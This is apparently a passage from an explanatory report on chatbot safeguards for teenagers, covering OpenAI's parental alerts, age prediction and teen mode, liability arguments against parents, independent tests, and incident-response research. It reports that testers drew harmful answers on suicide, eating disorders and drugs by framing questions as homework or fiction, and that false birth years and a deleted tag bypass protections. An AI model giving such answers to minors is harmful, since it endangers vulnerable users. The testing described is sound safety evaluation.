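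Age prediction is meant to reach families who never link accounts. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the software estimates users' ages from signals such as the hours they are active, their patterns of use and the age they gave. Adults wrongly treated as minors can prove their age with a selfie. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that anyone the system takes for a minor goes into the teen mode automatically. That mode also has rules against romantic language and suggesting that ChatGPT has feelings.

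If the 14-year-old with the false birth year had used ChatGPT, age prediction might have given him these protections without his mother's help. OpenAI couldn't have alerted her, because it wouldn't have known who she was.

OpenAI says in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) that it puts teenagers' safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals", but that they should keep access. Character.AI and Meta had by then taken their characters away from minors, though the comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI because far more teenagers use ChatGPT for schoolwork. OpenAI's latest child-safety measures, announced in November 2026 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, include a tool for detecting abuse images, which requires nothing from parents.

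### How a safeguard becomes an argument against a parent

Suppose a teenager dies after talking to a chatbot whose maker offers parents alerts, and his mother never linked her account. The company tells the jury that she ignored a free tool made for this danger. Each percentage point of fault that the jury shifts from the company to her reduces her award, and in Florida a share above 50% could bar her from recovering anything.

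A control built in good faith gives a company the same argument in court as one built with a trial in mind, and it may still protect other children. YouTube's lawyer made a version of this argument to the Los Angeles jury by citing parental controls.

The mother could reply that she didn't know the control existed, or that her son refused the invitation to link their accounts. She could also argue that linking them would have made no difference. To reduce her award, the company must prove that her negligence contributed to the death, which is hard if alerts often fail.

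A mother who did link her account to her son's but received no warning is in a much stronger position. In September 2025, OpenAI called parental controls "the most effective way" to put a teenager on its protected settings until age prediction arrived. She followed that advice, and may have watched her son less closely because she expected a warning. OpenAI would reply that it called its guardrails "not foolproof" in the same announcement. A jury would have to decide which statement a reasonable parent would rely on.

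### How many parents turn the controls on

OpenAI announced its parental controls, age prediction and teen mode without saying how many families had linked accounts. The best available comparison is Snapchat. In January 2024, Snap's chief executive told a Senate hearing that about 400,000 of the app's roughly 20 million teenage users in the United States (about 2%) had accounts linked to its parental tools.

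Uptake of ChatGPT's controls could be higher than 2%, because news coverage of the deaths has made parents more worried about chatbots than they were about Snapchat. But even if uptake were several times higher, most families would not be using them. At 2% uptake, download approval in the earlier hypothetical example would prevent about one serious harm every 12 years instead of four a year.

Common Sense Media's assessment of ChatGPT and the video app Sora gives some reasons for the low uptake of controls. Parents have to know that the controls exist, take the time to link accounts and get their teenager's permission. Even then, according to the assessment, determined teenagers can easily get around them. Each company also has its own system. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* (2025) argues that a patchwork of protections leaves parents "juggling different systems" while teenagers find the weakest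 one. It calls for large developers and smaller platforms to agree on minimum protections.

Not turning on a control is weak evidence that a parent was unusually careless, though it can still be careless even if most parents do the same.

### Tests of the alerts

In November 2026, news outlets reported that two of four linked parent accounts received no warning while researchers held high-risk conversations on the teenagers' accounts. The Center for Countering Digital Harm (CCDH), a campaign group called the Center for Countering Digital Hate until that year, ran the test and described it in a report, *Safety Not Found*.

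Brinsa describes the design most fully. CCDH created one teenager's account in each of the United States, Canada, Britain and Ireland, all on the free version of ChatGPT and registered to a 13-year-old. It linked each one to a parent's account and waited at least a day. From October 13 to 16, 2026, researchers asked ChatGPT the same 30 questions from each account, starting a new conversation for every question. Ten questions were about suicide and self-harm, ten about eating disorders and ten about drugs.

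The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful. They then spent up to 20 minutes on each of the other 71 questions, often presenting them as homework or fiction, and got harmful answers to another 49, for a total of 98 (82%). Many harmful answers also contained a warning or a helpline, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026).

The British and Irish parents each received an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The Irish parent later received another alert, which said that OpenAI would temporarily pause the teenager's account. The American and Canadian parents received nothing, though the researchers kept checking for at least five days. No parent received an alert about eating disorders or drugs.

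Four accounts are too few to estimate how often alerts fail. If the system normally warned 90% of parents in such cases, a four-account test would still produce two or more misses about one time in 20. The result is good evidence that a linked parent can't count on a warning, but it fits a failure rate of 20% nearly as well as one of 80%. Both misses were in North America, which may be a coincidence.

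A larger test gave a worse result. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers at Common Sense Media tried more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT before and after the teen mode launched. They explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts and received no alerts from them. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), by a member of the team, describes conversations lasting 15, 30 and 60 minutes. In one, the tester wrote about making a plan to end her life.

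| | CCDH | Youth AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| New linked accounts | Four | More than a dozen |
| Time between linking and testing | At least a day | Disputed |
| New accounts that produced an alert | Two | None |
| Older accounts | Not tested | Some alerts, after weeks of sensitive conversations |

OpenAI objected that linked accounts can take hours to become fully active, so most of the Institute's testing may have ended before the alerts were working. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert, according to Geo News. In CCDH's test, two of the four parents heard nothing even after a one-day wait, so slow activation probably doesn't explain every failure.

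CCDH's British and Irish accounts were new, yet their parents got warnings within minutes. This complicates the Institute's suspicion that alerts depend on weeks of accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is. History may make an alert more likely, but it can't be necessary. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the software missed the other conversations or a reviewer decided against contacting the parent.

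Some summaries make the alerts look worse by counting prompts instead of parents. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) puts the Institute's result at under half a percent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) quotes CCDH as saying that ChatGPT failed to notify parents "in almost all cases". But a parent needs only one timely warning, not one per message. By that standard, ChatGPT failed half the families in CCDH's test.

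Neither group is neutral. CCDH campaigns for tighter rules and says its earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Institute takes money from the technology industry, including makers of products it tests, which would more likely make it lenient than harsh. Common Sense Media had also advised OpenAI on the original controls and called them "a good starting point", which makes its later rating of ChatGPT as an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18 more convincing.

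### Tests of the other protections

The automatic protections had mixed results. The Institute found that the teen mode reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay. But ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that testers thought were needed, and it still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it as one.

In the same tests, age prediction failed to switch any accounts registered to adults to the teen mode over many days, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that predictions can change over time, so some accounts might have switched in a longer test. For now, entering a false birth year seems to be an effective way around the protections.

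Teenagers can also undo some settings that parents choose. During Study Hours, ChatGPT is supposed to guide a student through a problem instead of solving it, but the Institute found that a student could leave this mode by deleting a short tag from the message box. A parent who had turned on Study Hours would have no obvious reason to suspect this.

On October 7, 2026, the day the Institute released its findings, OpenAI published its own evidence. It reported that teenagers spent an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch. But an average is little help in assessing heavy use like that alleged in the Raine case, and a small percentage can still be many teenagers, since 2% of a million is 20,000.

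OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the conversations with a break reminder, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Many of those chats would have ended soon anyway. To learn whether the reminders work, OpenAI could withhold them from a random group of teenagers and compare how long the two groups kept talking.

### What usually follows an AI incident

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, looked for patterns in how organizations respond when AI goes wrong. They collected 9,705 entries from three databases of publicly reported incidents, each represented by one news article. They used a language model to extract and classify the responses, and could classify 6,893 entries. The incidents involve AI of all kinds, and few resemble the chatbot cases.

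The researchers started from an existing list of ways to reduce AI risks and found that it left out much of what happens after an incident. They added four categories:

- corrections and restrictions, such as limiting a product
- legal and regulatory action
- financial measures, such as compensation
- avoidance and denial

Between 77% and 81% of the classified entries, depending on the database, included at least one of these. The changes at Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI fit this pattern, since restrictions, lawsuits and payments came close together. OpenAI fits two categories because it publicly added restrictions to ChatGPT while denying in court that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death.

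Popchanovska and colleagues draw on a theory of crisis communication in which a company's response depends on how responsible people think it is. A company that few people blame can deny the problem, while one that most people blame has more reason to apologize or offer compensation. They argue that denial can prolong a danger by delaying information that regulators and the public need. On this theory, blaming parents could slow safety changes by reducing the pressure on the company, even if some parents deserve the blame.

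The study counts responses that news outlets reported, including promises. It doesn't check whether companies kept those promises or whether the changes worked, and the alert tests show how far a reported change can fall short. It also uses one article per entry, which favors quick responses. An article from the week of Garcia's lawsuit could have mentioned Character.AI's new hourly notice, but not the ban on open-ended chat that came 13 months later.

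### Why the dates can't show what caused a change

From August 2025 onwards, hardly a month passed without a new lawsuit, hearing, investigation or critical report about children and chatbots. A new safeguard would have followed shortly after one of these events whatever date a company chose, so the sequences above do not show that lawsuits made chatbots safer.

At least four pressures may have led OpenAI to add parental controls. The Raines sued in August 2025. Earlier that month, CCDH had classified more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT responses as dangerous, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. In September, federal regulators opened an inquiry and the Senate held its hearing. OpenAI also says it consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were then reviewing its restructuring plan. The company had a strong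 commercial reason to satisfy them even if no family had sued.

Age prediction is even harder to attribute to an incident. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) mentions alongside the announcement that OpenAI had faced seven lawsuits over psychological harm in 2025. But OpenAI had described the project that September, before those suits, so they could at most have affected its speed or final form. *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (Profit, 2026) points to a business reason: OpenAI was preparing to allow adult content. To offer erotica to adults, OpenAI would need some way to recognize children even if it had never been sued.

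Companies' own explanations help only a little in understanding why they made changes. When Character.AI announced its ban, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. It had good reason not to credit the lawsuits, because families could have publicly presented that as an admission.

Internal emails or budgets showing when and why a project began would be much better evidence. So would checking whether similar companies that faced no lawsuits made the same changes at the same time. The clearest cases are those in which a court imposed the change or a company agreed to it in a settlement, as happened to Meta in August 2026.
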